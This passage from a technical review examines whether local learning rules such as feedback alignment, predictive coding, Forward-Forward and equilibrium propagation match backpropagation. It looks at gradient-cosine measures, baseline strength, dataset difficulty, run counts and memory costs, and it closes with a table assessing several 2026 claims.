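If g is as long as the gradient and ηM = 0.1, a cosine above 0.05 between them is enough to reduce the loss, which allows an angle of up to 87°. If the step is short enough, any positive cosine is enough. *Frozen algorithms* (Raman and O'Leary, 2021) uses a similar expansion to show that every learning rule, including those that never estimate a gradient, must on average move against the gradient.

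However, the guarantee is weak. With the best choice of η, the guaranteed fall in the loss is cos²θ × ‖∇L‖²/(2M). The guaranteed fall per step is therefore a quarter of backpropagation's at a cosine of 0.5, and one hundredth at a cosine of 0.1. Raman and O'Leary consider a rule that tries a random change to all N weights and reverses it if the loss rises. Its average cosine is about √(2/(πN)), or 0.0008 for a million weights, so its guaranteed fall is less than a millionth of backpropagation's.

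The required cosine also rises as training succeeds, because the gradient shrinks near a minimum. If g doesn't shrink with it, the required cosine exceeds 1, which no direction can achieve. *Optimal plasticity for memory maintenance during ongoing synaptic change* describes this geometrically as the bottom of a valley, where every direction leads uphill.

A cosine that is positive at one point in training can turn negative later. In the two-weight chain with a target of 2 and a feedback weight of −0.5, the cosine starts at 0.32 but turns negative once w₁ drops below about 0.82. The loss then rises well above its starting value, but training still succeeds, and the cosine is 0.96 at the end.

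The condition also concerns only the training loss. A network can lower its training loss further than another network does and still classify new images less accurately, as Mansur and Zylberberg's widest end-to-end network did.

### What the cosine leaves out

The cosine's first omission is the length of the update, which appears on the right-hand side of the descent condition. Hao, Wan and Zhai (2026), in *What Accuracy and Gradient Cosine Miss*, show that this omission can be serious in residual networks of fully connected layers. Their form of feedback alignment trains each block to produce output along its feedback signal without limiting the size of that output. Under direct feedback alignment, the size of the final activities grew from about 10² to 10⁸ during training.

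This growth also made the cosine measurement invalid. The networks ended with layer normalisation, which rescales the activities to a standard size, so larger activities meant smaller gradients. Backpropagation's gradient at the deepest layer fell from about 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹. PyTorch uses a minimum denominator of 10⁻⁸ when it computes a cosine, so the reported figure no longer measured an angle.

An average over layers can hide large differences between them. In a network of four blocks, feedback alignment had an overall cosine of 0.23, but 0.01 in the lowest block and 0.95 in the highest. Direct feedback alignment did the opposite, with 0.39 in the lowest block and about zero in the highest. Other rules usually align worst in the early layers. Zihan and colleagues saw alignment fall furthest there when they dropped the conditions of their theorem. *Score Broadcast and Decorrelation* (2026) reports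 positive cosines in every hidden layer for a broadcast rule, but lower ones in the convolutional layers than in the last fully connected layer. Alignment also changes during training. In Casnici and colleagues' networks, it took several batches to rise, and in two of the layers it fell again at the end of training.

Small errors matter more when they always point the same way. If a local rule's update has a cosine of 0.99 with the backpropagation update, the perpendicular error is 14% of the update's length. Over 1,000 steps, this error moves the weights sideways by about 4.5 update lengths if its direction is random at each step, and by about 141 if its direction is constant.

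*On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (2020) assumes that the squared length of the bias is at most m‖∇L‖² + ζ², with m below 1. The first term shrinks with the gradient and only slows training. With m = 0.75, for instance, the guaranteed progress is a quarter of what it is without bias. Because of the constant term ζ², progress is guaranteed only while ‖∇L‖² is above ζ²/(1 − m), even without noise.

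Optimisers such as Adam may also make the cosine between raw updates a poor measure of how similar the network's actual steps are. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of that update's usual size, so small components count as much as large ones. If the gradient is (1, 0.01) and the local update is (1, −0.01), their cosine is 0.9998, but Adam's first step turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. Conversely, (1, 0.01) and (0.01, 1) have a cosine of 0.02, but Adam's first step is the same for both.

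Finally, the gradient may not be the best reference, because the steepest direction for a tiny step need not lead to the nearest solution. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) therefore compares updates with the shortest path to weights that solve the task. In the chain with w₁ = 1, w₂ = 2 and a target of 0, that path reduces w₁ alone. Backpropagation's update, (−4, −2), has a cosine of 0.89 with that direction. Predictive coding's update, (−0.8, −0.08), has a cosine of 0.995 with it, although its cosine with backpropagation's update is only 0.93.

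### Alignment and accuracy measured together

Zihan and colleagues call it a common finding that better gradient approximations give better accuracy. Their own rules fit this pattern, as do the weight mirror and Kolen-Pollack networks of Akrout and colleagues.

Boeshertz, Pascanu and Clopath (2026), in *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment*, suggest why alignment stalls in deeper convolutional networks. Under feedback alignment, the updates from 100 consecutive steps came to cover only about 12 effective directions, against nearly 100 for backpropagation. This limits how much further the forward weights can align with the feedback weights. Batch normalisation and Muon, an optimiser that gives every direction in an update equal strength, each raised both alignment and accuracy. In a network with four convolutional layers, switching from AdamW (a version of Adam) to Muon raised accuracy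 on CIFAR-10 from 58.3% to 69.8%. Adding random noise to the updates also spreads them over more directions, but it did not help.

The same changes helped backpropagation too. These are the top-1 accuracies for AlexNet:

| Setting | STL-10, feedback alignment | STL-10, backpropagation | ImageNet, feedback alignment | ImageNet, backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 49.0% | 71.1% | 0.1% | 53.0% |
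| AdamW with batch normalisation | 69.7% | 80.8% | 11.3% | 53.1% |
| Muon | 70.8% | 85.2% | 11.7% | 53.2% |
| Muon with batch normalisation | 76.4% | 86.1% | 20.2% | 56.6% |

On STL-10, feedback alignment with both changes beats backpropagation without them, but it trails the matched baseline by almost 10 points. On ImageNet, it trails that baseline by 36 points. Muon is not a local method either, since it needs a layer's whole update matrix.

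Hao and colleagues provide the clearest evidence against relying on the cosine. In a two-block network on CIFAR-10, feedback alignment had an overall cosine of 0.48 and scored 34.5%, while direct feedback alignment had a cosine of 0.19 and scored 29.7%. A network whose blocks kept their random starting weights scored 34.9%, and backpropagation scored 60.7%. Neither feedback method made its blocks more useful than random ones, even though both had positive cosines and accuracy well above chance.

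They then compared four rules in a four-block network, with a penalty that kept the activities from exploding. Two of the rules were probes built for the experiment. At each layer, State Bridge trains a predictor of the network's final hidden state and takes the gradient of the classification loss through that predictor. Credit Bridge trains a network to predict a single value for the layer's state and uses the gradient of that prediction.

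| Rule | Cosine in the deep layers | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Credit Bridge | 0.68 | 36.0% |
| Feedback alignment | 0.42 | 36.9% |
| State Bridge | 0.32 | 45.3% |
| Direct feedback alignment | 0.15 | 36.0% |

The local rule with the highest cosine did no better than the one with the lowest. Backpropagation, with a cosine of about 1, scored 53.2% under the same penalty, so perfect alignment was still best. Intermediate cosines predicted little about performance, at least in these small networks.

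State Bridge may have done better because it learned something about what the layers above do. *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (2026) uses a related method, which sends feedback through small nonlinear networks that stand in for the layers above. The paper measures how accurately each of these networks predicts the label, as well as how well the errors align. This accuracy rose steadily during training and was much higher than for other direct feedback methods.

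A learning rule can also reach good accuracy without aligning closely with backpropagation. Li's variant of predictive coding first settles the activities at the boundaries between groups of five layers, then those inside each group. In the 20-layer network it scored 51.44% on CIFAR-10, compared with 51.01% for backpropagation and 41.67% for standard predictive coding. Its alignment with backpropagation stayed below 0.7. A hybrid that used backpropagation to train the weights inside each group had higher alignment but scored 50.76%.

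This is parity at low accuracy, since Li trained for only five epochs and convolutional networks reach about 90% on the same images. Li also calls the method fully local, but adjusting a boundary activity requires sending an error back through the five layers above it. Stronger evidence comes from supervised layerwise losses, which are not claimed to follow the gradient. Ma and colleagues' AugLocal came within a percentage point of backpropagation on ImageNet, using short-range backpropagation in its heads.

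### Searching for local losses directly

If alignment is an unreliable guide, one could skip it and look for local losses that lower the global loss when the layers train together. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* automates this search. For each layer, the method lists products of at most four locally available terms, such as the squared length of the layer's output, or yᵀWx for input x, weights W and output y. The layer's local loss is a weighted sum of these products, and the search looks for the coefficients.

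1. Start many copies of a small network from random weights.
2. Train every layer on its own local loss for up to 500 steps.
3. Measure the global loss at the end, and use backpropagation through the whole training run to improve the coefficients.
4. Repeat thousands of times, then freeze the coefficients and test them on new classes of image.

Backpropagation is thus used to design the rule but not to apply it, and the result is a formula that a person can read. For the classification task, the first layer's loss contained products involving the second layer's weights and outputs, which gave the first layer some information about the second layer's activity. The gradient of such a product passes through the second layer's transposed weights, so the rule still requires weight transport, though only between neighbouring layers.

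The tasks are very small. For classification, the input was the 28 pixels in the middle row of an MNIST digit, with a random flip of sign. The network had layers of 16, 16 and 5 units (784 weights) and sorted the digits into five classes. The discovered rule reached 67% accuracy, compared with 71% for backpropagation and 63% when the first layer stayed at its random starting values. Fixing the first layer to the data's main directions of variation, which a Hebbian rule can find, gave 68%. On a second task, reconstructing the input, the rule achieved about 70% of the improvement that backpropagation gained from also training the first layer.

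The search was also unstable. The rules transferred only partly to a network with a wider first layer. Rules that used information from the whole network above each layer did worse than rules that used only the next layer, although the extra information should have made a better solution available. The study shows that separate local losses can work together without copying the gradient, but it used a network with 784 weights, so it cannot show whether they would do so at the scale of ImageNet.

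### What a proof of equality can offer

A rule whose updates exactly equal backpropagation's can at best match its accuracy, so any advantage must lie in hardware suitability, memory use or biological plausibility. If the local version scores higher, something else must differ, such as a regulariser, the optimiser or a weaker baseline.

The hardware argument needs separate evidence. *Predictive Coding Implemented as a Hardware Substrate Computes Gradients faster than Backpropagation* (Oh, 2026) proposes a chip with one core per neuron, which would update a layer of n units in about n clock cycles instead of n² serial operations. But this compares many processors with one, and n processors sharing backpropagation's n² multiplications would also need about n cycles per layer. *Learning at the Speed of Physics* (2025) applies equilibrium propagation to machines made of coupled oscillators, which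 settle physically. Al Mubasher and Awad find that the largest networks still train with global gradients or methods closely derived from them.

An equivalence proof shows that a circuit with the right wiring could compute the gradient, and anatomists then have to look for that wiring. Raman and O'Leary describe the fruit fly's mushroom body, a learning centre with 15 compartments, each defined by its own types of dopamine and output neurons. This arrangement allows more specific feedback than one reward signal broadcast to every synapse, but far less specific feedback than a separate error for each neuron.

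A rule that differs from backpropagation could turn out to be better, perhaps when learning tasks one after another, as Song and colleagues argue for predictive coding. But no theorem shows that backpropagation's results apply to it, so its accuracy has to be tested on each kind of network and dataset. Rules that match backpropagation only in a limit need both a proof and experiments. Kerjan and colleagues' centred equilibrium propagation has a proof, but on ImageNet it was still slightly less accurate than backpropagation and ran far more slowly.

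## How to judge a claim that local learning matches backpropagation

Most papers that claim a match support it with a table in which a local rule and backpropagation score about the same. Readers can check much of such a table without rerunning the experiments. It helps to know what backpropagation scores on the same images in other papers, and where the local method still relies on backpropagation.

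### How strong is the baseline?

Shen and Li's predictive coding method scored 92.76% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, and their tuned backpropagation baseline scored 91.54%. Wu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to 95.15% on CIFAR-10 with backpropagation, and one of their deeper ResNets reached 95.68%. The gap between the two ResNet-18 baselines is larger on CIFAR-100, where Shen and Li's scored 70.22% and Wu and colleagues' scored 77.74%.

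Wu and colleagues trained for 200 epochs with batch normalisation, while Shen and Li trained for 50 without it. Shen and Li's own matched baseline is therefore the right one for judging which rule is better in their network, and the 95% figure is not. But the 95% figure does show that both of their runs were two to four points short of what ordinary training achieves. A claim that a rule matches backpropagation needs a matched baseline, which must also be strong if the claim is that the rule could replace backpropagation.

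Shen and Li's results also suggest that their baseline may not be fully tuned. Its accuracy fell from 92.43% on VGG-9 to 91.54% on ResNet-18, whereas Pinchetti and colleagues' backpropagation runs improved from 90.02% to 93.21%, also in 50 epochs. Shen and Li searched over four learning rates, but the learning rate is only one of the settings that affect a network's accuracy.

Backpropagation's accuracy on CIFAR-10 can vary widely even within one paper. In Wu and colleagues' runs, it ranges from 72.71% for a two-layer vision transformer to 95.68% for ResNet-56.

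A weak baseline can reverse the ranking, as happened with Dendritic Localized Learning (DLL). Lv, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Dendritic Localized Learning*, modelled each unit on a pyramidal neuron, the most common type of cell in the cortex. One branch of the unit receives the signal from the layer below, another holds an expected value that depends on the layer above, and the cell body computes the difference as a local error. The expected values adjust until the errors satisfy

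errorₖ₋₁ = Θₖᵀ(φ′(zₖ) ⊙ errorₖ).

This is backpropagation's formula for passing errors down, except that a separately trained matrix Θₖ replaces the forward weights Wₖ. DLL is therefore close to predictive coding with learned feedback. Lv and colleagues report that it performs comparably to backpropagation.

Wu and colleagues reran DLL and many other local rules on CIFAR-10. Every method got the same optimiser, 200 epochs and no data augmentation. These are some of the accuracies, averaged over three runs:

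| Method | 3 convolutional layers | 6 layers | 9 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 79.26% | 85.30% | 86.12% |
| AugLocal | 80.68% | 84.79% | 86.69% |
| DLL | 82.37% | 83.05% | 82.56% |
| Nøkland and Eidnes, combined loss | 82.82% | 82.51% | 82.75% |
| Predictive coding, 20 settling steps | 79.03% | 83.67% | 83.01% |
| Difference target propagation | 75.54% | 66.84% | 56.94% |
| Self-contrastive Forward-Forward | 50.04% | 50.75% | 53.47% |
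| Forward-Forward | 47.98% | 52.31% | 54.05% |

Five local methods beat backpropagation in the three-layer network, counting two that are not in this table. None did with six layers, and only AugLocal did with nine. Someone who tested only the smallest network could have reported that DLL beats backpropagation by 3 points. With nine layers, DLL is 3.6 points behind, because backpropagation gained almost 7 points from the extra layers and DLL gained almost nothing.

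Reruns can also be unfair to the local rule. When a rerun and an original paper disagree by 30 points, the most likely explanation is that they tested different things. Self-contrastive Forward-Forward scores about 50% in Wu and colleagues' rerun, but its inventors reported 80.75% with a three-layer network. Wu and colleagues' version puts labels into the input, while the original learns from unlabelled images. The original Forward-Forward algorithm scored only 75% to 84% on MNIST in their ResNets, although Gong and colleagues got 97.35% from a network with two fully connected hidden layers. Wu and colleagues' version of DLL uses separate optimisers for each block and its head, so it may differ slightly from the rule that Lv and colleagues describe.

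### How hard is the dataset?

Wu and colleagues trained ResNets of 18, 24, 56 and 108 layers on four datasets to see how the gap between backpropagation and local learning changes with the task. They compared backpropagation with three local methods that train each residual block on its own loss. One uses Nøkland and Eidnes's prediction loss. Scalable Forward-Forward gives every block a classifier and averages their predictions. Distance-Forward compares a block's activities with a prototype for each class.

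In this table, the gap is backpropagation's accuracy minus that of the best local method. The "stronger" recipe adds heavier data augmentation and regularisation.

| Dataset and recipe | Gap, 18 layers | Gap, 108 layers | Backpropagation, 108 layers | Best local method, 108 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.02 | −0.02 | 99.68% | 99.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.09 | 5.38 | 95.40% | 90.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.10 | 11.08 | 78.19% | 67.11% |
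| CIFAR-100, stronger | 11.31 | 7.76 | 80.19% | 72.43% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 10.68 | 8.15 | 57.63% | 49.48% |
| Tiny ImageNet, stronger | 12.92 | 11.31 | 67.24% | 55.93% |

Every result comes from a single run, and Wu and colleagues treat differences below about 2 points as noise. On MNIST, the best local method was ahead of backpropagation at two depths and behind at the other two, never by more than three images in 10,000. On CIFAR-10, it was about 6 points behind at every depth. At 108 layers, the gap on the two harder datasets was 8 to 11 points. Depending on the dataset, one could therefore claim that the same methods match backpropagation or that they fail to.

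Some of the gap may come from the training settings, because backpropagation used stochastic gradient descent with weight decay while the local methods used Adam without weight decay. Wu and colleagues note that this difference produced no gap on MNIST, but they accept that a modest bias would not show up there, because every method scores about 99.7%. The stronger training recipe narrowed the gap on CIFAR-100 but widened it on Tiny ImageNet, where it also increased the image width from 32 to 64 pixels.

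Wu and colleagues' benchmarks offer little support for their claim that Forward-Forward's gap to backpropagation worsens with depth. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the best local method's gap was smaller with 108 layers than with 18 under both recipes. In the earlier CIFAR-10 rerun, the original Forward-Forward algorithm trailed backpropagation by 31, 33 and 32 points with three, six and nine layers. Dataset difficulty has a much clearer effect on the gap than depth does.

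### Does the result hold on larger images?

Chen (2026) built a strong Forward-Forward variant, DTG-FF, to test how far the approach would scale (*Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling*). Each convolutional layer squares its activities, averages them over regions of the image and divides them by a temperature that the layer learns. A fixed random matrix then converts the result into class scores. The layer trains on the cross-entropy of these scores, and no gradient passes between layers.

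The control has the same seven convolutional layers as DTG-FF, a head at every layer and the same 400-epoch schedule, but its gradients run through the whole network. DTG-FF scored 91.33% on CIFAR-10 and 67.28% on CIFAR-100, while the control scored 93.73% and 73.21%. A second random seed gave almost the same gaps. DTG-FF uses a separate optimiser for each layer. When Chen did the same for the control, its CIFAR-10 score changed by only 0.01 points.

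The control is well matched but not the strongest baseline. The same network with a single classifier at the top reached 94.80% on CIFAR-10 with backpropagation, which makes DTG-FF's gap 3.5 points instead of 2.4. The control also has trained heads and an ordinary classification loss, while DTG-FF has fixed heads and squared activities, so the experiment doesn't isolate how much of the gap comes from blocking the gradient.

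Chen also ran a synthetic task, in which a random three-layer network assigned labels to random points and other networks learned to predict them. As the number of classes grew from five to 50, the local rule went from 0.2 points behind the matched control to 2.0 points ahead, averaged over five seeds. On real images the trend reversed, and the local rule trailed by 2.4 points with ten classes and 5.9 with 100.

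Overfitting probably explains the synthetic result. With ten or more classes, the networks trained by backpropagation reached nearly 100% accuracy on their 20,000 training examples but scored 22 to 34 percentage points lower on new ones. DTG-FF's accuracy dropped by 15 to 18 percentage points. Training each layer separately made it harder to memorise the data, which helps when there is little data and the labels are arbitrary. An average of four backpropagation networks beat DTG-FF at every number of classes.

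CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain different images, so comparing results on them cannot isolate the effect of the number of classes. CIFAR-100 images also have a coarser set of 20 labels, and Chen trained on both the 20-class and 100-class labels for 50 epochs. DTG-FF trailed backpropagation by 8.0 points with 20 classes and by 11.4 with 100, which suggests that finer distinctions are harder for local training. But this was a single run, and neither method had finished learning. After 400 epochs the 100-class gap had shrunk to 5.9 points, so the length of training changed the gap more than the number of classes did.

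The largest test used ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, at 224×224 pixels. DTG-FF reached 49.4% with an eight-layer network, VGG11. Chen compares this with more than 75% for backpropagation, but that figure comes from another paper and a much larger network, ResNet-50. There is no backpropagation run with VGG11. Under DTG-FF, VGG11 also scored 7 points lower than the shallower network on CIFAR-10 and 12.5 points lower on CIFAR-100, so it may be a poor choice. Still, the ten-layer VGG network of Kerjan and colleagues reached 67.65% with backpropagation on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so a plain network could very likely do much better than 49.4% on a tenth of them.

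### Which parts still use backpropagation?

Local methods often keep some backpropagation, and a useful number to look for is the longest path that any gradient takes. In Wu and colleagues' rerun, AugLocal gave the lowest of six layers a head with five layers, the next a head with four, and so on. The lowest layer's error then passed through as many layers as it would under ordinary backpropagation, and the network as a whole did more backward computation. AugLocal's near-parity in that test says little about locality. (In Ma and colleagues' own experiments, the heads were much shallower than the network.)

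The ResNet comparison is also less local than it appears, because its training unit is a residual block with two convolutional layers and gradients pass through both.

Chen's paper uses the name DTG-FF for both a local and a non-local method. In the convolutional version, backpropagation trains only the final classifier and cannot affect the layers below. A version without that classifier, which adds up the scores from the fixed heads, did slightly better on CIFAR-10 (91.79%). In the fully connected version, backpropagation carries the classifier's error through all the layers. It scored 63.72% on CIFAR-10, compared with 16% to 17% for Forward-Forward training without a classifier. Chen states that this version is a hybrid but still presents the score as an improvement to Forward-Forward.

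A method may also get help that is easier to miss. It may use features or class groupings from a network trained earlier with backpropagation, or it may send errors back through exact copies of the forward weights, as Shen and Li's method does.

### What does "state of the art" cover?

The phrase "state of the art" usually applies to a category that the researchers define. Lv and colleagues claim state-of-the-art performance among algorithms that keep forward and feedback weights separate, use only local errors, and do not need separate phases for inference and learning. By their assessment, feedback alignment, predictive coding, perturbation methods and difference target propagation each fail at least one of these criteria. The original form of target propagation meets all three but is unstable in training, so their method has few serious competitors in this category.

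DLL's place in the category is also debatable. Lv and colleagues argue that its two signals can travel at the same time because they arrive at different parts of the neuron. But in their procedure, the expected values settle before the forward weights change, which looks very much like a second phase.

Chen claims that DTG-FF gets the best results of any Forward-Forward method on nine datasets. On CIFAR-10 it beats HCL-FF, another 2026 method, by 0.1 points (91.79% against 91.68%), and on CIFAR-100 HCL-FF is ahead by almost 3 points. On Tiny ImageNet, Chen reports 48.17% for DTG-FF and about 35% for the next-best method, but HCL-FF reached 48.46%, and Ghader and colleagues reached 49.87%. Chen's paper also credits several methods to the wrong authors, so its figures for other people's work need checking against the original papers.

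The comparison changes again when it includes a wider category of methods. In 2019, Nøkland and Eidnes also trained each layer on its own supervised loss and scored higher than DTG-FF or HCL-FF on both CIFAR datasets, though they used a different network.

### Which accuracy, and from how many runs?

A network's measured accuracy can depend on which classifier is used. Wu and colleagues' ResNet figures above come from a linear classifier that takes features from five stages of the network and sends no gradient back into it. They also recorded the accuracy of each method's own classifier. For backpropagation, the two accuracies differed by less than 0.4 points. For Scalable Forward-Forward, which averages the predictions of all its blocks, the method's own classifier was better by up to 3.2 points.

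The choice of classifier changes the size of the gap. With 108 layers on Tiny ImageNet and the stronger recipe, the best local method trails backpropagation by 11.3 points with a linear classifier. When each method uses its own classifier, the gap is 9.0 points, with backpropagation at 67.50% and Scalable Forward-Forward at 58.48%. The safest comparison uses the same kind of probe for backpropagation and the local method and, for supervised methods, also reports accuracy with each method's own classifier.

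The number of runs matters most when the lead is small. Over five runs on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, Shen and Li's method had a standard deviation of 0.85 points and their baseline had one of 0.36. The uncertainty in the difference between the two averages is therefore

√((0.85² + 0.36²)/5) ≈ 0.41 points.

The 1.2-point lead is about three times the uncertainty, so it is probably real. With a single run of each method, the uncertainty would be 0.92 points, and the lead could easily be luck.

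Some local methods vary far more than this. Layer Collaboration, a Forward-Forward variant, scored 72.47% on MNIST with 56 layers and 89.94% with 108 in Wu and colleagues' tests. With one run of each, a reader cannot tell whether depth or chance caused the difference.

Training both methods on the same data for each seed and comparing their accuracies is a good way to handle large variation between seeds, as Chen did on a synthetic task. Each seed created a new labelling network, so accuracies varied by 4 to 17 points between seeds, but the difference between the two methods varied by only about 0.6 to 1.5 points.

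Papers also differ in which epoch they report. Wu and colleagues tested their networks after every epoch and reported the best score, which overstates accuracy because it uses the test images to choose the result. If a network has stopped improving and its test accuracy fluctuates independently between epochs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best of 50 epochs will be about 0.7 points above its typical score. A method whose accuracy fluctuates more will gain more.

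Wu and colleagues checked the effect of picking the best epoch by recalculating every gap from the final epoch. Backpropagation's lead almost always grew, by as much as 1.2 points, so that choice had slightly favoured the local methods. Chen avoids the problem by reporting the last epoch. Another solution is to set aside some training images, use them to choose the epoch and the settings, and evaluate on the test set once.

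### What does the method cost?

Local training should save memory, because layers need not store their activations for a later backward pass. Chen tested this on a laptop graphics processor with 8 GB of memory, using VGG11, 224×224 images and batches of 128:

| Training method | Peak memory | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, whole batch | 8.18 GB | 14 |
| Backpropagation, batch in two halves | 4.18 GB | 157 |
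| Backpropagation, batch in four quarters | 2.19 GB | 157 |
| Backpropagation, recomputing activations | 6.35 GB | 92 |
| DTG-FF, whole batch | 7.90 GB | 138 |

DTG-FF ran ten times faster than plain backpropagation because backpropagation overflowed into the computer's main memory. The standard remedy is to run the batch in parts, add up the gradients and update the weights once at the end. With the batch split in two, backpropagation needed about half as much memory as DTG-FF and was 14% faster.

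Chen fairly concludes that memory does not justify Forward-Forward at this scale, but the 7.90 GB figure makes DTG-FF look worse than it is, because a local method could also split its batches. When both methods fitted in memory, with 32×32 images and equal batches of 256, DTG-FF used 3% less memory and processed 8% more images per second. The memory saving should grow with depth.

Local learning can also require extra parameters. The largest language model that Wu and colleagues trained with layerwise losses had 587 million parameters in total, because every layer needed its own output table for the whole vocabulary. Their results table lists only the 124 million in the shared network. Even with the extra parameters, the model predicted text worse than the one trained with backpropagation, with a perplexity of 42 against 28 (lower is better).

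### The claims of 2026

In their August 2026 survey, Al Mubasher and Awad found no strictly local rule that matches backpropagation at the largest scales. They say they would change their minds if a strictly local rule, or one based on a known synaptic mechanism, matched backpropagation on full ImageNet or on a GPT-class language model with comparable training compute.

The rules that come closest to backpropagation in accuracy still send an error signal back from the output. Besides the weight mirror and Kolen-Pollack learning, Al Mubasher and Awad cite Product Feedback Alignment, which avoids explicit weight symmetry. Its better version reached 69.30% on ImageNet with ResNet-18, against 69.69% for backpropagation. Al Mubasher and Awad classify such methods as gradient approximations, not local plasticity.

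Kerjan and colleagues' June 2026 result also fails the test. They used equilibrium propagation to train a network on full ImageNet and came within 1.5 points of the baseline, but training took 12 times as long and the feedback used the transposed forward weights. The two findings are therefore compatible. Al Mubasher and Awad did their last full search in June, and their account of equilibrium propagation goes only as far as downsized ImageNet images.

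The compute condition arguably penalises equilibrium propagation for running on a graphics processor, but the physical systems that could settle by themselves are still very small. The word "strictly" also excludes many methods, including AugLocal, which uses backpropagation in its heads.

The table applies the questions in this section to the main claims of 2026.

| Claim | Baseline | Hardest image test (local / backpropagation) | What is not local | Assessment |
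|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Li: predictive coding reaches backpropagation's level in deep networks | Tuned, but weak for ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet, 61.1% / 59.2%, one run | Transposed forward weights | Near-parity after 50 epochs, at three to four times the training time |
| Zihan and colleagues: a local rule matches self-supervised backpropagation | Same network and loss, modest scores | ImageNet, 44.2% / 48.5% | The best ImageNet variant uses the top layer's activities | Near-parity on small images only |
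| Yao and colleagues: HCL-FF is the best Forward-Forward method | Same number of parameters | Tiny ImageNet, 48.5% / 64.4% | Class groups from a network trained beforehand | Strong on CIFAR for its category, far behind backpropagation on Tiny ImageNet |
| Chen: Forward-Forward falls further behind on harder real images | Well matched on CIFAR, none on ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-100, 49.4% / no matched run | The final classifier | Good evidence on CIFAR, weak evidence on larger images |
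| Wu and colleagues: the gap grows with difficulty and depth | Strong, but with a different optimiser | Tiny ImageNet, 55.9% / 67.2%, one run | Gradients inside each residual block | Convincing for difficulty, doubtful for depth |
| Kerjan and colleagues: equilibrium propagation comes close to backpropagation on ImageNet | Same network and shared settings | ImageNet, 66.2% / 67.7% | Transposed forward weights | Near-parity, at 12 times the training time |
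| Al Mubasher and Awad: no strictly local rule has reached parity at ImageNet scale | Requires comparable compute | ImageNet | Strict locality is part of the test | Consistent with the June ImageNet result |
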